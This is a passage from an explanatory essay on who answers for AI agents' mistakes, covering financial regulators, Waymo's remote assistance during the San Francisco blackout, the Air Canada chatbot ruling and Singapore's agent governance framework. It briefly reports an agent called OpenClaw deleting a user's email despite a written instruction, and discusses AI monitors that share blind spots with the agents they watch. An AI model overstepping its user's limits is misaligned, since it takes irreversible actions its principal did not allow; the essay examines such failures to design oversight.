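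In November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress. A technology company may need the FCA's authorisation if its agent provides payment services or financial advice, whatever the company calls itself.

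The statement covers customers' agents too. When an agent asks a bank to send £2,000 to a seller, the bank has to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept such payments and what liabilities they would take on. An approval limit at the bank helps little, because an employee can see that the payment is large but not whether the customer wanted it.

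### Senior managers' personal accountability

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm's most senior managers need the regulator's approval, and a written statement lists each manager's responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule, the Financial Conduct Authority can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regime will stay unchanged, although the law firm expects clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

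The regime therefore directs blame towards someone with the power to prevent the failure. The director of payments can lower the limit, hire more reviewers or switch the agent off, while a reviewer with three minutes for each payment can do none of this. Blaming the reviewer would make them a moral crumple zone, held responsible for a failure they had little power to prevent. The director also has a strong personal reason to ask for evidence that the controls work. Utah removed a similar incentive when it agreed not to discipline physicians who serve only as named prescribers for Doctronic.

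A manager has less power over AI that the firm buys from a vendor. In the October survey, 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material came from third parties, and 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for such systems. The FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible whether the firm builds or buys its AI. A director who cannot inspect a vendor's model can still refuse to buy it, restrict what it may do, or insist on new tests before each update takes effect.

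What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when an agent acts unexpectedly. The National Law Review's summary of good practice includes managers seeking information and expert help to understand the risks in their area. For the payment agent, good evidence might include the reasons for choosing £10,000, the results of tests with planted errors, and a record of how the director responded to reviewers' concerns. A director who approved the agent after seeing only a vendor's demonstration would have a much weaker defence.

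### Objections to detailed rules

Financial firms in Britain want to know how existing rules apply to AI, but they disagree about how much more the FCA should write. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, an industry body's response to the Mills Review, reports that some members see value in non-binding examples, while others want further clarification only where evidence shows a clearly defined problem.

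A fixed rule could do harm. A £10,000 limit might be far too high for an agent that pays small refunds and far too low for one that settles trades between banks. Requiring a person to approve every action would bring back the 500 hours of daily reviews and encourage rubber-stamping. Hong Kong's securities regulator reached a similar conclusion after surveying 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates, 30% of which already used agents. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that the regulator wants controls proportionate to an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve each output or action.

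But general principles also leave firms unsure how to apply them. The trade association UK Finance (2025) told British regulators that it was unclear how existing principles apply to agents, particularly on liability. Firms can also comply with a vague principle on paper without doing the work it requires. The Paypers reports that the FCA thinks many firms are still investing too little in governance.

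Regulators have mostly avoided detailed rules for AI. The FSB describes its practices as neither an international standard nor a prescriptive approach, and the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* on the British government's website supports outcome-focused regulation over new AI-specific rules. A reasonable middle course is for regulators to require every firm to set and justify approval triggers and total caps, but let each firm choose the figures. The FSB's final text comes close to this for triggers, though no firm has to follow it.

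### AI that monitors agents

Approval limits leave 9,500 payments a day that nobody in the bank reads. Checking them by hand would take 475 hours. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* takes the June draft as a sign that human oversight is reaching its limits and that AI will have to do much of the monitoring. It mentions JPMorgan's plans for agents that can run on their own for hours. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that the risks can "materialise at great speed", perhaps before staff know anything is wrong.

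The draft describes "AI-in-the-loop", in which software monitors the agents and people respond to its alerts. Suppose a monitoring system examines the 9,500 small payments, of which ten are wrong. If it flags 80% of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones, staff receive about 103 alerts a day, eight of them for wrong payments. At three minutes each, the alerts would take just over five hours to review. The bank would need a fifth reviewer, and it would find most of the errors that its payment limit misses.

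The FCA is taking the same approach to its own work. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the FCA's plan for a "market first responder" agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day and wants AI to pick out early warning signs so that supervisors can spend their time on complex cases.

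This approach can fail when the monitor and the agent make the same mistakes. If both run on the same model, a forged invoice that gets past one may well get past the other, and the 80% detection rate will not apply to the cases that matter most. The bank can reduce this risk by using different models for the two and adding simple rules that do not use a language model, such as the cap for each recipient. It should also give the monitor information that the agent did not use, such as the supplier's bank details from an older record.

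People still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and find out what the monitor misses. Reading a random sample of the unflagged payments won't help much when only two in about 9,400 are wrong, since a sample of 100 has only about a 2% chance of including either one. Planting errors works better, and the bank can use the same errors to test both its monitor and its reviewers. The FSB draft states that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring, so the director of payments has good reason to ask for those test results before raising the agent's limit.

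## Remote staff for driverless cars

A driverless taxi can stop at a junction and request help from a person, but unlike a payment on hold, it stands in the road while it waits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 driverless cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote staff on duty to help them. Staff usually answer within seconds, but during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that staff fell behind, and stationary cars held up an ambulance and fire crews.

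### How a car asks for help

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driving seat. The driving software contacts remote staff when a situation is ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual pattern at a construction site, where the software sends staff a question about which lane the cones close. A remote worker looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video.

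Staff can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. For example, Waymo's cars don't normally cross private driveways, but a remote worker can suggest a path across one to let a truck through a narrow, blocked street.

The software checks each suggestion from a remote worker against what the car's sensors detect, and can delay or reject it. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The software keeps trying to solve the problem while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers. After answering, the worker returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car. If a car still can't move, Waymo sends a roadside crew to collect it.

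This is supervision by exception, but nobody watches the cars continuously. Staff learn of a problem when the software sends them a question or detects a collision, so if it makes an error with high confidence, the car may get no help until it hits something. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

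### Advice or remote driving?

A remote driver controls the steering, accelerator and brakes over a network, so even a short delay can cause a crash. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, but its remote staff do not drive the cars, and each car's own software handles braking and steering throughout.

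Other companies set different limits on remote driving. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. The closest Waymo comes to remote driving is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to get it off a fast road. In February 2026 Waymo said that nobody had used it outside training.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, doubts that this distinction settles who is driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a single input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that, on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation, a Waymo car that requests help could be treated as dropping briefly from Level 4, where it needs no human driver, to Level 2, where a person must supervise.

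An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 supports his concern. A Waymo car stopped near a school bus that was picking up children, and its software sent remote staff a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB found that six vehicles passed the bus in total and that no crash occurred. The software could have rejected the wrong answer but followed it, so the worker's answer led the car to break the law even though the worker never steered it.

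### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

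Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights failed around noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. Waymo started returning some cars to depots at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars stationary at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and sped up parking cars or calling them back.

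Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the Commission's definition of one that cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to collect it in the rest. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a Commission conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to disclose the number of stops. Waymo released it three weeks later.

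KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, mistaking a count of 1,593 stops for a count of vehicles. Some of the stops also had causes other than dark traffic lights, such as ordinary congestion. The count therefore doesn't show how many cars were stuck at dark lights waiting for an answer.

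According to the SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also made it slower to answer the hotline.

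Two days after the power cut, Koopman told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is largely right, since Waymo kept the service open for almost an hour after requests surged. But the surge happened because the software routinely sent requests for confirmation, which managers could have changed before the power cut.

### How the queue grows

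Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how quickly staff answered them, but an invented example shows how a backlog forms. Suppose 60 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 120 a minute. On an ordinary day a large fleet sends 60 requests a minute, and cars rarely wait long. Then a power cut raises the number to 300 a minute. The queue grows by

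300 − 120 = 180 cars a minute

After ten minutes, 1,800 cars are waiting. If staff answer them in order at 120 a minute, the last car waits another 15 minutes. Even if new requests then fall back to 60 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 60 a minute and takes half an hour to clear.

On an ordinary day this team would seem well staffed, because it can handle twice the usual number of requests. When cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, their requests mostly spread out. If an average of 60 a minute arrive independently, the standard deviation is √60, or about eight. More than 120 in one minute would be nearly eight standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen. This calculation doesn't apply during a power cut, because the same dark traffic lights lead every car in the area to ask for help.

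Hiring more people is an expensive way to prepare for such a day. With 120 workers, the queue would still grow by 60 cars a minute, and after ten minutes the last car would wait two and a half minutes. Reducing the number of requests works better. If the cars had information about the power cut and sent only 40% as many requests, the original 60 workers could handle the resulting 120 a minute.

In San Francisco, an answer from remote staff helped a car only until it reached another junction where it needed confirmation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, an average of at least eight per car if the 829 cars made all the crossings, so the same car could join the queue repeatedly. Stationary cars also got in each other's way. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which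 is difficult if remote staff treat every car as a separate case.

Any organisation that relies on escalation can have this problem. A shop's refund desk may easily handle a few disputed parcels a day but fall far behind when a courier's warehouse burns down. The delay is less serious for the shop's customers than for passengers in a driverless car, because the customers can wait at home.

A queue for remote staff does less harm if the car can get out of the way without waiting for an answer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if nobody answers a driverless Aurora truck, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of cars available to passengers. Both approaches assume that the vehicles can find somewhere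 to stop, which is harder in a city full of stationary traffic.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights, so that managers can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. Marking an area is probably the more useful change because one decision can replace thousands of separate answers, though a wrong decision could affect every car in the area.

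At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved staffing for major incidents, trained hotline staff and started to prioritise urgent problems. It would not tell the city's elected supervisors how many extra people it had hired or how many remote workers it had per car. It also declined to commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices.

Robotaxis stalled again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, some cars reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not reach disabled cars through the traffic. Removing some cars took three to four hours. More remote staff would have done little to help a car with a flat battery in the middle of a crowd. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the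 state to make companies show in tests that their cars can handle large public events.

### What Waymo told Congress

Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven driverless-vehicle companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some remote staff work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

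According to Waymo's letter of 17 February, about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only American staff belong to the Event Response Team, which handles collisions, contact with the police and other complex cases.

All remote staff must have a driving licence and a clean driving record, and pass drug, colour-vision and spatial-recognition tests. Those in the Philippines also need a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, good English and training in local American road rules. Workers must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it, and they retrain every six months. If they make a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they have had more training.

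Waymo refused to disclose how often its cars ask for help, how often the answers change a car's plan, or any crashes and near misses that remote advice had contributed to. It called this information confidential. Markey's office found that none of the seven companies would reveal how often remote staff intervene. The office also criticised Waymo for being the only one with overseas staff and for not requiring them to hold an American licence.

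Waymo's secrecy is a more serious concern than its workers' distance from the cars. An extra delay of a tenth of a second from the Philippines matters little when a worker takes several seconds to answer, and the worker who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. Asking about workers' licences is more reasonable, because they need to know American road rules. But without knowing how many requests the workers receive, nobody outside Waymo can judge whether 70 people are enough on an ordinary evening, let alone during an emergency.

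TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, visited a remote assistance centre in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guide to good practice. Waymo (2025) publicised the audit in November, a month before the power cut. The audit offers some reassurance about training, but a company with well-trained staff can still have too few of them.

### New rules in California

Days after the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University said it showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). No federal standards covered this work when Markey's office published its report in March 2026.

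California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and that local officials can restrict the cars' access to an area during an emergency. Police can also issue citations when a driverless car breaks traffic rules. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July.

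A dispatcher who gets through in 30 seconds instead of 53 minutes can report a blocked fire engine much sooner. The rule covers calls from emergency services, but not the questions that cars send to remote staff. Someone must also still move the car after the call is answered. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that in March a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it away after it blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin.

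### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles much of the question of who is responsible for driverless cars before they become common. It distinguishes between cars with a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control, and cars without one.

A user-in-charge can, in certain circumstances, claim immunity for offences caused by how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is primarily responsible instead. If the car drives itself through a red light, that company would normally answer for the offence. The company must also ensure that the car still meets the legal test for self-driving. The government's safety principles will aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent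 human drivers, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*.

This protects the person in the car from becoming a moral crumple zone. They need that protection because someone relying on the car to drive cannot react as quickly as a driver. The protection depends partly on how handovers work. The Act provides for "transition demands", in which the car tells the user to take control. If a car gave only two seconds' warning before a junction, it would be unfair to blame the user for what happened next.

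A car without a user-in-charge may carry only passengers or freight, or nobody. A licensed operator must oversee its journey and will be responsible for detecting and resolving problems such as breakdowns. According to Mondaq's version of the same article, using such a car without this oversight is an offence.

If a power cut like San Francisco's happened in Britain under this system, the authorised entity would be responsible for how each car behaved at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and the operator for getting stranded cars moving. Waymo, which makes the driving software and runs the service, would have no other company to blame if it held both roles. But if a taxi firm bought its cars from a developer, the firm could complain that the software sent remote staff too many questions, and the developer could complain that the firm had too few staff to answer them. The regulations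 and the contract between the two companies would have to settle such disputes.

The government will also be able to act when nobody has crashed. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Act lets it issue notices to companies that breach a requirement even if road users have suffered only "inconvenience" or "annoyance", which a blocked junction would surely cause.

Much of the system is not yet working. The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. The official text of the Act marks the chapter on operator licensing as "prospective", and that chapter mainly lets the government create a licensing scheme through later regulations. The government has postponed full operation of the Act from 2026 to late 2027, according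 to an encyclopedia entry on the Act.

### Would fewer interventions make driving safer?

Waymo's crash record is the best argument for leaving more decisions to the car. Waymo reports in its letter that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The company puts the reduction in San Francisco at 88%. The software does not drink, get tired or look at a phone. Even if the true reduction were half as large, replacing human drivers with such cars would prevent many injuries.

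Asking remote staff also has risks. The car in Austin had stopped near the school bus, then drove past it because of a remote worker's answer. In San Francisco, a precaution left cars standing in junctions. Waymo reports that its cars now ask for help less often per mile as the software improves, which should leave staff more time for difficult cases.

The crash figures come from Waymo itself and are already old. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, so the total has probably more than doubled since. The 127 million miles are also too few to show much about deaths. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, with about 40,000 road deaths, or one per 80 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause one or two deaths over the distance Waymo reported. Crash statistics also leave out any harm to patients when a stationary robotaxi blocks their ambulance.

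The record also comes from cars that could request help from remote staff. As with Utah's physician-approved prescriptions, it shows how safe the software and the people are together. It can't show whether the cars would be as safe if they requested help less often. Requests might fall because the software has become better at handling unusual junctions, or because it has become overconfident.

Waymo could distinguish these explanations by recording, before each answer arrives, what the software would have done without it, then checking later whether the software or the worker was right. If the software did better on questions about dark traffic lights, dropping those questions would make the cars safer. The cars should keep sending staff questions about school buses if staff did better on those. Waymo reasonably argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars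 drive. These comparisons would be much more informative, and regulators could request them by type of question.

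## Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Britain's law on driverless cars specifies in advance which companies must answer for them. Few other agents are covered by a specific law, so a customer who loses money usually has to rely on general rules about contracts and negligence. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia used such rules to make Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed. The ruling did not settle who inside the company should have prevented the mistake. Singapore's government published detailed guidance on that question in 2026.

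### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the reply, which said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

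Moffatt bought the outward flight for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return flight for C$845.38. An employee had said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the call covered late applications. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chat the following February. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

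### Why Air Canada lost

Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

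Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot's statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Moffatt lost money as a result, and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full price.

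The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The damages were $20 too low by the tribunal's own figures, which shows that people also make mistakes in routine cases. The two tickets cost $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the ruling, and the reduced outward fare with tax and charges comes to $464.23, not $474.23.

### What the ruling establishes

Moffatt could enforce the order through the provincial court, but the decision does not bind courts, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a discussion list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called the analysis superficial but expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

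Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on terms in its tariff (its published conditions) without supplying them. The ruling therefore does not establish how much testing would count as reasonable care, or whether a well-drafted contract term could protect other companies. A company that could prove thorough testing might defeat a negligence claim, leaving the customer to bear the loss.

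The chatbot in Moffatt only gave information. If an agent had instead booked a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, the passenger would be complaining about an action rather than a false statement, so the claim might depend on contract law. The CMA says that under British consumer law, a business is responsible for what its agent does, as it would be for an employee. The Canadian ruling suggests the same result, but the tribunal did not have to decide such a case.

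The order came almost 15 months after Moffatt's application and covered one passenger. If the chatbot gave other people the same answer, each would have had to notice the error and bring a claim, which many people would not do for $650.

### A bank that needed its staff back

A company also needs enough employees to handle what its software cannot. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" on its phone line. It reversed the decision in August.

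The bot identified each caller's question and passed the call to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said that automating simple queries would let staff concentrate on complex ones that "need empathy and experience", so by its own description the system left those calls to people. The public dispute was about how many calls still reached staff, not about particular calls the bot had mishandled.

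The bank had claimed that the bot reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union reports that management then admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank conceded the roles were not redundant and said it had apologised. The workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

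A useful bot can lead to this mistake. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 calls a week and its bot handles 20% of them, leaving 8,000 for staff. The bank concludes that it needs fewer staff. If calls then rise by a quarter, to 12,500, staff are back to 10,000 calls, and these are harder on average than before because the bot handles the easy ones.

The 45 jobs were under 2% of the bank's 2,400 or so contact-centre jobs, so the reversal doesn't show that banks can't automate customer service. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45 workers, says that AI is good at routine tasks but that more complex issues need a person. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but she had also spent several years helping to develop scripts for the bank's messaging system.

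Other companies have restored jobs too. KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press story from 2026, reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs. Hiring managers who had restored jobs told the recruitment firm Robert Half that AI needed more oversight than they had expected and could not replace employees' knowledge of how the organisation worked. Nobody knows how common such reversals are, partly because companies have little reason to publicise them. Current agents can also handle calls that 2025 systems could not.

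### Singapore's framework

The tribunal treated Air Canada as a single body. In its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations on how to divide responsibility for an agent among their own teams and their suppliers. Much of the framework lists what organisations "should consider". Version 1.5, published in May 2026 and updated in June, takes account of comments from more than 60 companies.

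The framework has four dimensions, and the first is assessing an agent's risks and limiting them in advance. Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, did this for its IT helpdesk by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check the work. Its agent handles 60% of requests on its own, and these are simple ones such as password resets. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

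IMDA then advises organisations to make people "meaningfully accountable", which covers the division of duties and the design of human oversight. The other two dimensions are technical controls, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and preparing users. Users should know what the agent can do and which data it can reach, and employees should keep the skills to do the work themselves in case the agent fails.

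### Duties inside the deployer

Under the framework's suggested division of work, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, which data they may access and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set basic protections and attack the systems to find weaknesses. Employees who use agents complete training, follow the rules and report faults.

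The professional services firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for three agents that together draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the agents serve a proper purpose and remains accountable for their responsible use and human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

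IMDA also recommends giving every agent its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is a weak point in the framework, because a supervising agent needs an owner itself, and a customer who asks a department for an explanation may find that no one there thinks it is their job to give one. An organisation that wants a particular person to answer for an agent has to go further than IMDA's advice on identity and name that person, as PwC does.

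### Duties of developers and suppliers

Several companies may contribute to one agent. A developer trains the model, another company provides the platform, others supply tools, and an app developer combines them into a product. IMDA addresses its advice to the deployer, so a supplier's duties depend largely on what the deployer gets into the contract. IMDA suggests including terms on security, performance and data protection, and asking suppliers to disclose what their agents can do, restrict each agent's access and log its use of tools. EU law, by contrast, gives both developers and deployers some duties directly.

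A deployer that can't get these terms should reconsider the purchase, build its own system or give the agent less to do. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, keeps vendors' agents inside the vendors' own products by default, so that the agents can't act freely across MSD's other systems.

MSD is big enough to negotiate. A small travel agency that buys a standard chatbot will probably have to accept the seller's terms, including any limit on compensation. The framework can't change that imbalance, but the agency still controls what it uses the chatbot for. It could, for example, send every question about refunds to an employee.

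### Checkpoints for approval

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes actions, including any that may create legal liability, and before irreversible ones such as payments. It also recommends requesting approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

Each approval request should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, the reviewer may have to write down a reason before deciding. The coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent needs different levels of approval for different actions. It can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, which lasts for one session. A suspicious command needs new approval even if the user has already allowed similar ones.

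IMDA suggests blocking an action if the reviewer is unreachable. This is sensible for a payment, but waiting can also do harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stood at dark junctions in San Francisco. The deployer therefore has to decide, for each checkpoint, what the agent should do if no one answers.

### Checking that oversight still works

To detect approval fatigue, IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, and to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If reviewers rarely overrule the agent, they may be checking carelessly, or the agent may be good. Reviewers also need training in the agent's typical failures and enough expertise to judge its work.

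Direct tests are more informative than these measurements. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, includes attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions and the approval step work. It also recommends having the system enforce approval where possible, rather than relying on a written instruction like Yue's.

### The framework applied to Air Canada

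The framework appeared more than three years after Moffatt's flights and was written for agents, but its division of work also suits a chatbot. The ruling does not identify anyone at Air Canada who was in charge of the chatbot, so the roles below are illustrative.

| Task | Who would do it | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | The head of customer service | Decide that the chatbot may quote fare rules but not reword them |
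| Build the limits | The product team | Make it answer bereavement questions with text from the official page |
| Check the answers | The product team and a fares specialist | Ask it about late applications before launch and after every change |
| Correct the error | The chatbot's owner | Fix the reply and search the logs for other passengers who received it |
| Compensate the customer | Air Canada, through an employee allowed to pay | Refund the difference in fares |

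IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. A chatbot sends one with every reply, so an employee would have to read each reply before the customer saw it, which would save the airline little work over having the employee write it. Most of the oversight of a chatbot therefore has to happen earlier, when people set its limits and test its answers. The fares specialist needs to ask the question in the ways a grieving passenger might, such as "I've already flown, is it too late?"

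The framework doesn't replace the law on who pays. Air Canada owed the money whichever team had made the mistake. If a supplier had broken its contract, the airline might have recovered the cost from the supplier, but Moffatt would not have had to wait for the two companies to agree. If the employee who admitted the error in February 2023 had been allowed to refund up to, say, $1,000, they could have ended the dispute a year earlier.

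### Can one person own the outcome?

When there is a named owner, people know where to send a complaint. Without one, the employee who noticed the chatbot's error might have told the fares team, which would have replied that its page was correct. The web team might have said the software was running normally. Both teams would have been right, and passengers would have kept getting the wrong answer.

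One objection is that no single person controls what an agent does. A developer can update the model, the fares team can change the policy, and the product team can rewrite the instructions, so an owner who has done everything properly may still face an error that started with someone else. If the company then blames the owner, it creates another moral crumple zone.

Naming one owner for each agent also fails when agents conflict. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each owner could truthfully report that their agent had followed its instructions, even though the customer had not received the promised refund. It would be better to give the whole refund process one owner, who would have to resolve the conflict. PwC's use case owner has a similar role and is accountable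 for the work of three agents.

The owner also needs a way to correct mistakes. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only six clearly showed where someone or something could stop an action, two showed how to recover from a bad one, and one showed how to challenge it. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls that they don't publish, but the gap between monitoring and the other controls is large. With a complete log, an owner can explain a mistaken booking but still needs a way to reverse it.

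### Answering without being to blame

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply to the objection about control by separating being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation to the people affected. They may justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by showing that they could not reasonably have known about the problem. They are open to blame only if they can do neither.

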